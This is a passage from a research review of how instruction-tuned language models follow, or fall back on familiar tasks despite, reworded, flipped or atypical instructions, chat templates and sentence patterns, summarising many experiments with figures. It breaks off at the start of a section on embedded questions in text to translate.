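If tuned models ignored their instructions, rewording one would make no difference. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, found that it does. They asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for more than 80 benchmark tasks and collected 319. They then compared these with instructions that the models had seen in training. All five models did worse on average with the new wordings, by 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points. (The introduction reports a drop of 6.9 points for the largest Flan-T5 model, but the results table gives 2.2.)

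Results varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, accuracy changed by less than a point for four of the five models. On tasks with several categories, two Alpaca models lost 14 points or more. Sun and colleagues think MMLU suffered less because the students' instructions for multiple-choice questions resembled those in training. The models' internal states for new and old instructions were closer together on MMLU than on the other tasks, though across datasets the link between distance and lost accuracy was weak (p = 0.08). Within the Flan-T5 family, the accuracy gap between old and new instructions did not shrink as model size increased from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

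Across seven datasets, the largest Flan-T5 model performed better on average with familiar instructions for the wrong task than with suitable instructions it had not seen in training. In one example, the task was to identify the language of a sentence, but the familiar instruction was to name the category that four words belong to.

The redundancy argument can explain this if applied within the instruction. Kung and Peng count one definition for each of the 756 training tasks in their experiments, and between 5 and 10 wordings for each T0 task. With so few wordings, a model can identify the task from a few characteristic words, and learning the rest of the instruction's meaning reduces the loss little further. A familiar wording then works partly as a label that triggers a learned behavior, such as picking one of the listed options. The wrong instructions in this experiment called for the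 same output format as the right ones, and the input still showed the choices, so the learned behavior was often correct.

Sun and colleagues tried to make different wordings of an instruction produce the same output. They kept the model's parameters fixed and trained a soft prompt, a short sequence of extra vectors placed before the instruction. They used GPT-4 to paraphrase the training instructions. To the usual loss, they added a penalty for differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the original instruction and under a paraphrase, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

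The revised version of *Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* reports that training a soft prompt with a penalty for treating paraphrased instructions differently raised scores on BIG-bench tasks with unseen wordings from 42.9% to 46.6% for Alpaca-7B and from 51.9% to 53.7% for Flan-T5-3B. Gains on MMLU were smaller. Without the penalty, the soft prompt produced almost no gain, and tuning all of Flan-T5's parameters on the paraphrases lowered its BIG-bench score to 42.3%. The penalty helps the model treat equivalent instructions alike, but it can't teach the model to distinguish instructions that ask for different things, because every paraphrase asks for the same thing as the original.

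*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) describes an extreme case of instructions acting as labels. Penman froze Qwen3.5-9B and trained an adapter, a small added network that alters the model's internal state at a marked part of the prompt. The adapter received each instruction as a vector that the frozen model had computed from a phrase, and the model was supposed to follow that instruction for the marked text. Penman trained the adapter on 66 instructions, 25 of them for different answer languages.

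The model followed the trained instructions 50 to 85% of the time. It followed unseen instructions from the same families in 0 of 120 tests. The adapter substituted the nearest trained instruction, so the model produced French when asked for Italian, for example. Inside the adapter, twenty language instructions differed mostly along two directions, so the signal for Italian was a blend of the signals for other languages.

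Penman's setup differs from ordinary instruction tuning because the language model's parameters never changed and the instruction reached it through the adapter instead of as text. The model would have had no trouble with a written request for Italian. Still, the result shows that training on a few dozen instructions can produce something like a lookup table, with no entry for a new request. Penman suspects that handling new requests would take at least a hundred times as many instructions. But when the adapter only had to help the model find text marked with a named concept, such as "spoilers", it scored 95% on both new and trained concepts.

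### Many wordings and many tasks

Training on more varied instructions can mean varying the wording or varying the task, and these have different effects. Paraphrases all request the same task, so if the layout already determines the task, reading the instruction does not improve the model's predictions, however many paraphrases the training data includes.

In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using one fixed instruction in each training run, and then tested them with paraphrases of that instruction. Tuning reduced the variation in performance across paraphrases by 54 to 71% in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the overall change was indistinguishable from zero, though it differed reliably depending on the training instruction.

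Training on one wording thus made the smaller models less sensitive to wording. They may have learned what the paraphrases have in common, or they may have learned to ignore the instruction and always judge relevance, which would eliminate variation across wordings. Choi's test instructions all call for the same judgment, so they can't distinguish these explanations. An instruction to label relevant passages "Irrelevant" would distinguish them, because only a model that uses the instruction would change its answers.

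In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found in experiments with four models that training on many paraphrases raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce how much the result on a given example varied with the wording. No single wording was best for every example, and on average 54% of the variation came from particular combinations of wording and example.

Sadrieh traces part of the problem to the training updates. For 57% of the parameters, at least two paraphrases produced updates in opposite directions, and averaging the updates reduced their size by about a fifth. Two methods that resolve these conflicts parameter by parameter nearly halved the variation across paraphrases in fully tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. The conflicts suggest that the models were still treating equivalent requests partly as different prompts.

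Varying the task can do more, if there are enough different tasks. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) trained small GPT-2 models to apply written replacement rules to sequences of symbols. Each sequence appeared with many different rules, so the model could not work out the output from the sequence alone and had to use the rule. Even so, models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, despite a million training examples, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change happened sharply at around 400 rules.

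Making the instruction necessary was therefore not enough in this setting. With few rules, a model can fit the training data by memorizing what each rule does, much as Penman's adapter apparently did. The threshold of 400 comes from these small networks and artificial rules. A pretrained model that already understands English may need far fewer examples of a new kind of request.

In controlled experiments, Zhang, Wang and Charton (*Only-IF*, 2024) found that models followed unseen instructions only when the training data covered sufficiently different semantic domains. Variety within a narrow domain did not produce robust generalization. Adding data from outside the specialty also improved specialist models, and new kinds of instructions helped more than extra data of the same kind.

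A broad instruction-tuning dataset can still lack variety within a particular format. It might contain a million different requests, about poems, code and travel plans, while every four-option question in it comes with an instruction to choose the correct option. Reading the instruction then still doesn't help the model predict the responses to those questions. Varying the names of the moves in Sokoban worked because it changed the same prompts that had tied the model to the old names.

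## Instructions to give a wrong, opposite or disfavoured answer

Swapping two labels is one of the smallest changes an instruction can make to a familiar task. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested usual, neutral and flipped labels on much more than film reviews. They called the method verbalizer manipulation, after the verbalizer, the rule that matches each category to a word.

They used nine datasets with two categories each. Three are about sentiment or emotion, three about whether one sentence follows from another, two about whether two sentences mean the same thing, and one about whether a sentence is subjective or objective. Each dataset had twelve pairs of labels. Three pairs were natural: the dataset's own label names, 1 and 0, and "yes" and "no". Six were neutral, such as "lake" and "river". The last three were the natural pairs reversed. The prompts contained no demonstrations.

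GPT-4, ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model, the strongest models of the time, did nearly as well with neutral label names as with natural ones. Reversing the natural pairs lowered ChatGPT's score by 11.8 points on average and GPT-4's by 15.7. Both models did worst when the dataset's own label names were swapped, scoring about 50%, the same as random guessing.

GPT-4's average of about 50% combines datasets on which it nearly always followed the instruction with others on which it almost never did. Swapping the label names lowered its accuracy by only 5 points on SST-2, a set of film reviews, but by 99 points on SICK, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A model guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, so GPT-4 must have written the usual label on practically every SICK item.

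Li and colleagues suggest that judging whether one sentence follows from another takes more reasoning, which makes the swap harder. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4's average with neutral labels stayed close to its average with natural ones. It couldn't have done so if GPT-4 had also failed with neutral labels on these three datasets. Another possibility is that the SICK labels, "entailment" and "contradiction", rarely appear as a pair outside such benchmarks, which would make them unusually strong cues for the original labeling. Asking for step-by-step reasoning greatly improved both models on these datasets, but across all nine, ChatGPT still scored 16.8 points lower than with natural labels, and GPT-4 24.3 points lower.

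In other model families, larger models did not always do better. With reversed labels, the larger OPT-IML model did worse than the smaller one, and Flan-T5 got worse before it got better as size increased. Both families scored well below 50%. For the largest model in each family, swapping 1 and 0 was easiest, swapping "yes" and "no" was harder, and swapping the dataset's own label names was hardest. The substitution is equally simple in all three cases, so the difference probably comes from how closely each word is tied to its category.

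Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, reused the nine datasets and twelve pairs of labels to test how further tuning affects instruction following. They trained two Llama chat models on questions about images or captions. Nearly every version then followed the labeling instructions less well, but the decline tended to be smaller when the training examples specified an output format. Their score measures word overlap, so "the movie review is positive" scores only 0.4 when the expected answer is "positive". Some of the decline may therefore come from longer answers rather than wrong labels.

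### Wrong options, opposite sentiments and doubled answers

Farajidizaji and Raina tested instructions to give wrong answers to science questions as part of a larger experiment with three tasks and nine datasets. Their atypical instructions asked for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They wrote three versions of each instruction and kept the rest of the prompt the same. One multiple-choice version asks only for an incorrect answer. Another tells the model to work out the correct option, avoid it, and select an incorrect one. They tested five Qwen3.5 models, which have between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters and share an architecture and a post-training recipe.

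Their Instruction-Following Failure Rate measures how often a model that solves an item under the standard instruction gives the same answer under the atypical one.

Under the standard instruction, the 27-billion-parameter model correctly identified the sentiment of 90.24% of 3,276 short texts, such as social-media comments, or about 2,956 texts. When the instruction asked for the opposite sentiment, it still gave the true sentiment for about 81 of those, a failure rate of 2.7%. (These counts are approximate because the published percentages are averages over three wordings.) Across all the texts, its answer matched the true sentiment about 327 times, or 10%, but the other 246 matches were on texts it had misjudged under the standard instruction. In most of these cases, it presumably followed the new instruction by reversing its mistaken judgment, which produced the true label. The raw 10%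 therefore overstates the failure rate almost fourfold.

The table gives the failure rates in percent for all nine datasets.

| Task and dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong option: RACE-Middle (reading) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| Wrong option: ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong option: OpenBookQA (science) | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
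| Opposite sentiment: short informal texts | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Opposite sentiment: film reviews | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| Opposite sentiment: financial news | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| Doubled answer: MAWPS | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Doubled answer: ASDiv | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Doubled answer: MultiArith | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

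The largest model usually followed the instruction and the smallest usually didn't. The results on short informal texts are the most informative, because the smallest model could already do the task. Its accuracy under the standard instruction was 88%, compared with 90% for the largest, but its failure rate under the atypical instruction was 95.7%. In this family, models can get much better at following an atypical instruction while barely improving at the task itself.

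When a multiple-choice prompt asks for a wrong answer, the probability of following the instruction is split among three letters, which could explain some of the failures. The opposite-sentiment task has only one valid answer, but the two smallest models failed on it about as often as on multiple choice. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (2023) reported similar trouble in earlier models on questions with only two options. Knowing the right option is enough to identify the wrong one in that case, but the models did not pick it reliably.

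The improvement with size is uneven. On all three multiple-choice datasets, the 2-billion-parameter model failed more often than the smallest model. One possible reason is that the smallest model guessed more of its correct answers. A correct guess can easily become a wrong answer when the prompt changes, and the wrong answer then counts as following the instruction.

On film reviews and financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed more often than the 4-billion one, but its results depended heavily on the wording of the request. Its average failure rate on financial news was 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the three wordings. Three percentages with that average and spread must include one below 7% and one above 84%, so the model followed one wording almost every time and failed to follow another most of the time. A test with only one wording could easily have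 counted this model as either a success or a failure. At 27 billion parameters, the spread on this dataset was about 1 point.

The most surprising exception is MultiArith, where the failure rate rose from 5.2% at 9 billion parameters to 17.7% at 27 billion. The dataset has only 180 problems, and these rates correspond to about 7 failures among 141 solved problems and 31 among 175. The larger model solved about 34 more problems, which were probably harder. If doubling the answer is also harder when the problem is hard, including these problems could explain part of the rise. The prompt also forbids any explanation, so the model has to solve the problem and double the result without writing out the steps. A model that returns the undoubled number may have reverted to the usual task or stopped before doubling the result.

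A low failure rate on arithmetic does not show that a model followed the instruction, because the rate counts only answers equal to the original result. A model that returns 37 when asked to double 12 is not counted as failing. The sentiment task avoids this problem because any label other than the true one is the label requested. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only 40% of the MAWPS problems under the standard instruction. Its failure rate of 24.2% shows that it usually changed its answer, but not that it usually doubled it. The share of answers equal to twice the original result would show how often it did.

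For multiple choice and sentiment, Farajidizaji and Raina compared only the scores of the permitted answers at the first position of the reply. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Scoring the Wrong Question* how this method can go wrong. They gave Qwen3 models a prompt that contained one question with lettered options and then asked for a number. The models usually wrote a letter first and the number afterward. The permitted numbers therefore had almost no probability at the scored position, but the method still returned a result.

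Farajidizaji and Raina ask for the same letters or labels that they score, which makes such a severe mismatch less likely. But in one sentiment prompt, they tell the model to determine the correct sentiment first and then output the opposite. A model that wrote "positive" and then "negative" would break the rule to return only one word, but it would still have reversed the answer. The test would count this as ignoring the instruction. Reading the full reply would distinguish it from a reply that did not reverse the answer.

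Farajidizaji and Raina tested only one model family, Qwen3.5, with its reasoning mode switched off. Their results are good evidence that failures decline steeply with size when Qwen3.5 answers directly, but the pattern may not hold for other families. They also tested no base models, so the experiment leaves open whether instruction tuning created the habit.

### Instructions that build on the correct answer

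An instruction to double an answer keeps the original task and adds a step. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of such added steps, built from five sets of multiple-choice questions. Its instructions include writing the correct option's text backward, adding one to it if it is a number, and sorting only the incorrect options. In the baseline, models give the letter of the correct option. All the models could reason in writing before answering.

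GPT-4o gave the correct letter 81% of the time at baseline. Across the modified instructions, its score fell by an average of 29 points, or 36% of its baseline. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct started at 83% and lost 41% of its baseline. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 90% of its baseline and the 72-billion-parameter model lost 37%. Their scores fell by similar amounts, 33 and 30 points, but the smaller model's drop was a larger percentage because its baseline was only 36%.

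These drops overstate the influence of task priors because some of the instructions are difficult in themselves. For example, a model receives text as tokens, so writing a word backward requires it to infer which letters each token contains. Asking for the text of the correct option instead of its letter is a cleaner test because it requires almost no extra skill. This change lowered scores by about 20% on average, though GPT-4o lost only 4 points. Murthy and colleagues observed that some models kept giving letters, as would be expected if the task prior were strong.

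In some of the benchmark's other failures, models changed an answer they should have kept. For example, an instruction to add one to a numerical answer and leave any other answer unchanged has no effect when the answer is a word. Yet GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which Murthy and colleagues group as frontier models, lost about 10 to 15% on most instructions of this kind. A model that kept giving its usual answer would have lost nothing, so these errors must have another cause, such as confusion about whether the condition applied. An overall drop on such a benchmark therefore can't be read as a measure of task priors. The figures describe models from 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable.

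### Playing someone who is wrong

More recent experiments often ask for wrong answers as part of a role. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), seven tuned models with 4 to 120 billion parameters played a student who had given a wrong answer and then received feedback from a teacher. A convincing student would correct the mistake only when the feedback addressed the misunderstanding behind it. The models corrected themselves at high and nearly equal rates whatever the feedback was.

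This is weaker evidence of a task prior than a plain refusal to answer incorrectly. The prompt gave the student's wrong answer but not the misunderstanding behind it, and any feedback from a teacher gives a student some reason to reconsider. But a model that was really playing the student should have responded differently to relevant and irrelevant feedback. Either the model's own knowledge of the right answer or a trained habit of agreeing with the user would explain why it didn't. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls a related problem "competence leakage" and looks for it in 3,339 utterances by simulated pupils in conversation with human teachers.

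Detailed instructions can produce wrong answers in bulk. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, needed incorrect solutions to arithmetic problems as training data for Qwen3.6-27B and other models. They told the model writing the solutions that reaching the true answer was a failure, described how to work in a single slip, and forbade it to correct the slip at the end. They also discarded solutions whose final number was right, so the finished data can't show how often a model gave the right answer despite the instructions. They were left with wrong answers to at least 1,672 different problems at each of five levels of wrongness. Instructions can also ask for partial failure, as in *Inverse IFEval* (2025), where one task is to get only five of ten questions right.

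### Phrases that training disfavors

An instruction can also conflict with something the model learned to value or believe. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) studied this in conversations where the model appeared to have already broken the instruction.

Camassa and Shiller began each conversation with an instruction to answer every question with the same phrase, such as "I love being helpful". They then scripted the model's next replies to always give a competing phrase, such as "I hate being helpful". After 1 to 50 scripted turns, the model answered a new question by itself. It counted as complying if it used the instructed phrase, not the scripted one. They tested 13 models, with 420 conversations for each model and instruction.

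Averaged over models and conversation lengths, compliance was 0.32 when the instruction asked for "I love being helpful" and 0.18 when it asked for "I hate being helpful". The difference was similar for facts, with compliance of 0.33 for "The earth is round" and 0.23 for "The earth is flat", each with the other phrase as the scripted reply.

The averages hide very large differences between models. The table shows six of the 13 models. "Fixed phrases" covers the two pairs above and a neutral instruction to answer "USA" after scripted replies of "EU". "Varied replies" covers translation, code, writing style and stated preferences. The last column is compliance with favored fixed phrases minus compliance with disfavored ones.

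| Model | Fixed phrases | Varied replies | Favored minus disfavored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% | 1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% | 81 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% | 28 points |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 57% | 22 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 38% | 0 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% | 0 points |
| Mean of all 13 | 27% | 43% | 12 points |

Llama 3.3 almost always followed the instruction, even after 50 scripted turns, while Qwen3 235B almost always copied the script. Scores on a hard science benchmark did not predict compliance with fixed phrases.

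The effect of trained preferences is concentrated in a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time with the favored phrases and 6% with the disfavored ones. The average gap among the other 12 models was about 6 points. Seven of the 13 models had a gap of 3 points or less in either direction. These small gaps don't prove that the models had no preference, because the gap can't be large when a model nearly always or almost never complies.

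The pattern is less consistent in longer replies. When Camassa and Shiller told models to work a like or dislike of being helpful into ordinary answers, the average gap in compliance was 4 points, but GPT-5.2's compliance was 48 points higher with the favorable instruction and Kimi K2's was 51 points higher with the unfavorable one. A general reluctance to express a dislike of helping would not explain Kimi K2's result.

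### What the scripted conversations mix together

At least three influences act on the model's final reply. As a rough description, let I be the pull of the instruction, D(n) the pull of n scripted turns, and v the trained preference for saying "I love being helpful" over "I hate being helpful". The log odds of complying are then

- I − D(n) + v when the instruction asks for "love" and the script has "hate"
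- I − D(n) − v when the instruction asks for "hate" and the script has "love"

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2v, so the comparison can reveal a preference between the two phrases. It can't show whether that preference made the model resist an instruction to say "hate" or a script containing it, because Camassa and Shiller always swapped the two phrases together.

The neutral pair provides a rough baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 49% over the five fixed-phrase instructions, which implies that it complied about 60% of the time when told to say "USA". Its compliance was about 27 points higher for the favored phrases and about 54 points lower for the disfavored ones. The baseline is rough because "USA" is also shorter and has nothing to do with helpfulness or the shape of the earth. A conversation with no scripted turns would be more useful, because it would show whether a model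 will say "I hate being helpful" when only its training opposes the request. Even the shortest conversations in the experiment contain one scripted turn.

Longer scripts also push the instruction further back in the conversation, so D(n) combines the effects of repetition and distance. The script can also be evidence of what the user wants. In one conversation, Hermes-4 70B was instructed to translate questions into Russian, but the 43 scripted translations that followed were in French. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that the user had probably made a mistake and wanted French. That conclusion may be wrong, but it reflects an attempt to interpret the conversation rather than simple neglect of the instruction.

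Camassa and Shiller tested a version of the neutral instruction that warned the model about the scripted replies. Compliance rose in five of six models, including from 14% to 54% in Gemma-3 12B, but fell from 100% to 52% in Llama 3.3. Camassa and Shiller attribute this fall to the smaller number of trials, but a change that large is unlikely to be chance with 15 trials at each of several conversation lengths. The average change across the six models was 8 points, with a confidence interval from −25 to 41.

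For these reasons, a low score in this experiment does not measure task priors. A base model would also tend to copy an earlier reply, and post-training may weaken that tendency. In OLMo 3.1 32B, compliance rose from 4% after supervised tuning to 11% after preference training for fixed phrases, and from 4% to 22% for varied replies. Reinforcement learning did not increase compliance further in either case.

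### Variety of output and the effect of reasoning

Most models complied more often when their replies varied from turn to turn. This could be because varied replies required them to read each question, or because a varied script is harder to copy. Camassa and Shiller used three models to separate these explanations. In one test, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces only one word. In another, it ignored the question and wrote a few sentences about a random animal or a geography topic.

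GPT-5.2 complied 10% of the time with the neutral fixed phrase, 17% when classifying, and 79% and 94% in the two versions of the random-facts test. The corresponding figures for Gemma-3 27B were 8%, 20%, 42% and 40%. In these two models, varied output raised compliance much more than reading the question did. In Llama 3.3, varied output lowered compliance, from 99% with the fixed phrase to 51% and 73% with random facts. Llama 3.1 also complied less often with varied replies in the main experiment. Camassa and Shiller call output diversity the primary factor, which is too strong a conclusion when only two of the three models support it.

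Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without reasoning before the reply, and both scored higher with it. Hermes-4 70B rose from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on varied replies. GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% on varied replies and scored 64% on fixed phrases with reasoning. Its fixed-phrase score without reasoning is 17% in this comparison but 10% in the main results, which cover the five fixed-phrase instructions. Both scores are labelled "fixed-output", and Camassa and Shiller don't explain the difference, but the improvement is large from either baseline.

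In at least one of the remaining failures, the model answered incorrectly even though its reasoning reflected the instruction. Hermes-4 had to answer "USA" after eight scripted replies of "EU". In its reasoning, the model described the earlier replies as mistakes and concluded that every answer from then on should be "USA", but it then answered "EU".

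## Sentence patterns, chat templates and embedded questions that trigger a familiar task

An instruction to give a wrong answer competes with every other feature of the prompt that suggests the usual task. Experimenters can isolate the effect of one such feature by changing only that feature and keeping the request the same. Researchers have done this with the grammar of a sentence, the role markers around a message, and questions inside a text that the model is supposed to translate or rewrite.

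### The grammar of a question

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked whether models associate grammatical patterns with particular topics. They described each pattern by its part-of-speech template, the sequence of word classes in a sentence. The template of "Where is Paris located?" is adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. Sentences with very different meanings can share this template. If most training questions with this template were about geography, a model could learn to give a geographical answer whenever the template appears.

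To separate grammar from meaning, Shaib and colleagues put each prompt in five forms. The exact form keeps a wording from training. The synonym form swaps in words of similar meaning ("Whereabouts is Paris situated?"), and the antonym form swaps in opposites ("Where is Paris undefined?"). The disfluent form uses random words that are the right parts of speech, which gives nonsense such as "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" These four forms have the same grammar. The paraphrase, "Can you tell me where to find Paris?", keeps the meaning but changes the grammar. In one case they report, a model answered "France" to the nonsense question, an answer it can't have derived from the question's meaning.

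To control what the models learned, the researchers built a correlation between subject and grammatical pattern into the training data. They took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organizations and creative works, and wrote each kind of fact in its own pattern, with one for facts about countries, for example, and another for facts about genres. They then tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 of these sentences. At test time, a fact appeared either in its own pattern or in one used only for a different subject during training. The table gives the share of correct completions for the 13-billion-parameter Instruct model.

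| Form of the prompt | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The smaller models showed similar drops with the exact wording, from 0.93 to 0.42 and from 0.92 to 0.51, so larger size did not prevent the drop. Base versions of the models behaved much the same after this training.

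The models clearly learned the planted pairing, but it is less clear that using it was a mistake. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording neutral, so a sentence about a country describes the place only as having "a fundamental association" with something. The wording doesn't specify whether the answer should be a country or a genre. Apart from the name of the place, the grammatical pattern was the best evidence the model had of which fact to supply. The drop from 0.94 to 0.40 therefore shows that a model can pick up such a cue, but not that the cue overrides a clear request.

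The nonsense prompts also suggest that grammar alone is not enough to produce a correct answer. In all three models, nonsense in the right pattern produced fewer correct answers than nonsense in the wrong one (0.24 against 0.25, 0.22 against 0.27, and 0.13 against 0.24). "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" worked, but most prompts like it failed. The paraphrases are further evidence, since the largest model got 84% of them right despite their changed grammar. The best evidence that the models neglected meaning is the antonym row, where replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference.

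A model can also infer a task from the parts of a damaged prompt that still make sense. *How Important is "Perfect" English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) scrambled the letters of translation instructions until people could no longer read them. The models sometimes reported an error or asked for clarification, but frequently translated the sentence anyway. The names of the two languages and the sentence itself were intact, which was apparently enough. Similarly, "Paris" and a question mark may be enough for a model to answer "France", regardless of the grammar.

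The evidence is weaker for released models, where nobody planted a correlation. Shaib and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B on FLAN data that it had trained on, including short posts to label by sentiment and pairs of sentences to compare. They couldn't know which wordings the model had seen with which items, so they counted a wording as familiar for an item if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it answered incorrectly. They then tested altered versions of both. When the alteration used synonyms, accuracy on the sentiment task was 0.85 for familiar wordings and 0.48 for unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36.

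Sorting the wordings by their results makes some gap almost certain, because a model that fails with one wording will probably fail with a near copy of it, whether the cause is grammar, an odd choice of words or a hard item. The nonsense versions are more informative. Shaib and colleagues propose that a model that relies on grammar should do well on nonsense in a familiar pattern, while one that relies on particular words should do badly. On the sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.15 on nonsense in familiar patterns and 0.14 on nonsense in unfamiliar ones, so it looks more like the second kind. This agrees with the earlier finding that a familiar wording can work like a label.

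GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret. When comparing sentences in familiar patterns, it scored 0.89 with nonsense instructions and 0.44 with synonyms. Grammar can't explain the difference, since it is the same in both versions. The two sentences were still in the prompt and may have indicated the task, as they seem to have done for T0++. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model was trained on FLAN. They also found that associations of this kind can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

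### The chat template as a cue

A chat model's template appears in nearly every conversation used to tune it, while the grammar of prompts varies. Experimenters can also easily isolate its effect by removing the template without changing the wording of the instruction.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, did this with five tuned models and nine tasks, most of which allow many good responses. In one task, ROCStories, the model continues a short story from its opening. For this and five other tasks, they sampled ten responses to each of 512 prompts. A separate model turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the variety of the responses to a prompt was

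D = average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two responses, and the average runs over all 45 pairs. D is zero if the ten embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the responses differ more in meaning. Yun and colleagues then averaged D over the prompts.

On ROCStories, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.19 for variety with its chat template and 0.38 without it. The other four models also wrote more varied stories without the template, with scores rising by 0.11 to 0.26. Across all nine tasks, variety was higher without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. When asked for random news, a model using the template wrote overwhelmingly about science, but without it the model also wrote about sports, health and politics.

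Four versions of the prompt help show which part of the template matters:

- the full template, with its special tokens and role names
- a fake template with the same layout but meaningless markers in place of the special tokens
- the plain words "user" and "assistant", with no special tokens
- the instruction alone

In three models, the two intermediate versions recovered only part of the lost variety, so the special tokens are not the only cue. Anything that looks like a turn in a conversation seems to have some of the same effect. The template also made the model's next-token probabilities more concentrated early in the response and reduced the benefit of sampling at a higher temperature, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

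Yun and colleagues also tested whether an instruction could undo the template's effect. They kept the template and asked a smaller Llama model to be creative. On ROCStories, this raised variety only from 0.20 to 0.23, while removing the template without the request raised it to 0.38. On travel recommendations, the request worked better than removing the template, but on book recommendations it made the answers less varied. The template limits what such an instruction can do on some tasks, but the model can still respond to it.

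### What a model loses without its template

The variety score D doesn't measure whether a response is good or on topic, so ten unrelated passages would score very well. To see what else changes, Yun and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one dataset, once with a chat template and once with plain instructions. The table compares variety on ROCStories with scores on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), the checkable constraints of IFEval, and programming (HumanEval).

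| Tuning format | Prompt format | Variety | GSM8K | IFEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | – | 26.2% | 18.0% | 25.6% |
| Template | Template | 0.36 | 39.4% | 30.9% | 16.5% |
| Template | Plain | 0.47 | 23.9% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| Plain | Plain | 0.40 | 43.6% | 31.4% | 12.8% |

The model tuned with a template lost all its gains in mathematics and instruction following when the template was missing, and scored slightly below the base model on both. The model tuned on plain instructions did well without a template. Performance depended on the prompt matching the tuning format, and the template itself seems to have added little.

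On programming tasks, by contrast, the tuned model did much better without its template. Yun and colleagues suggest that programming prompts already have plenty of structure. The prompts also have the model continue a piece of code, which is close to what a base model does.

The variety scores only partly fit the idea of a switch. On ROCStories, the model tuned and prompted with plain instructions scored 0.40, not far above the fully templated version's 0.36. Most of the extra variety on this task therefore came from prompting the model in a format it had not been tuned on. On a task with longer creative prompts, though, the plainly tuned model scored 0.53, close to the mismatched version's 0.55 and well above the templated version's 0.42. On that task, the absence of role markers seems to have increased variety even without a mismatch.

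Two results don't fully fit the matching explanation. The best IFEval score in the experiment, 53.4%, came from a version that used one of several chat formats at random. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that applying the chat template lowered accuracy on mathematics problems in all six models, usually by a lot. Each of those prompts included a worked example, which may have shown the model how to answer without the template.

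Kwon and Zou's 2026 replication, *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, covered more models but only one prompt. They asked fourteen models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with and without a chat template. Most answers with the template compared time to a river or a weaver, while answers without it also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Kwon and Zou show the difference in a plot of embeddings but give no score, so the result confirms the direction of the effect but not its size.

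In their main experiment, Kwon and Zou gave models short openings with no topic, such as "Let's think step by step." With the chat template, models often asked what the user wanted to think about, but without it they carried on writing about a very wide range of subjects. Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou attribute to the amount of exam material in Qwen's training. Removing the template had a drawback here too, since 6.8% of the outputs ended up repeating the same phrase over and over.

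### Questions in a text to be translated

Suppose a user asks a model to translate a list of questions into German, and it answers them instead. The instruction is ordinary and clear, but the model treats the questions as requests rather than as text to translate.

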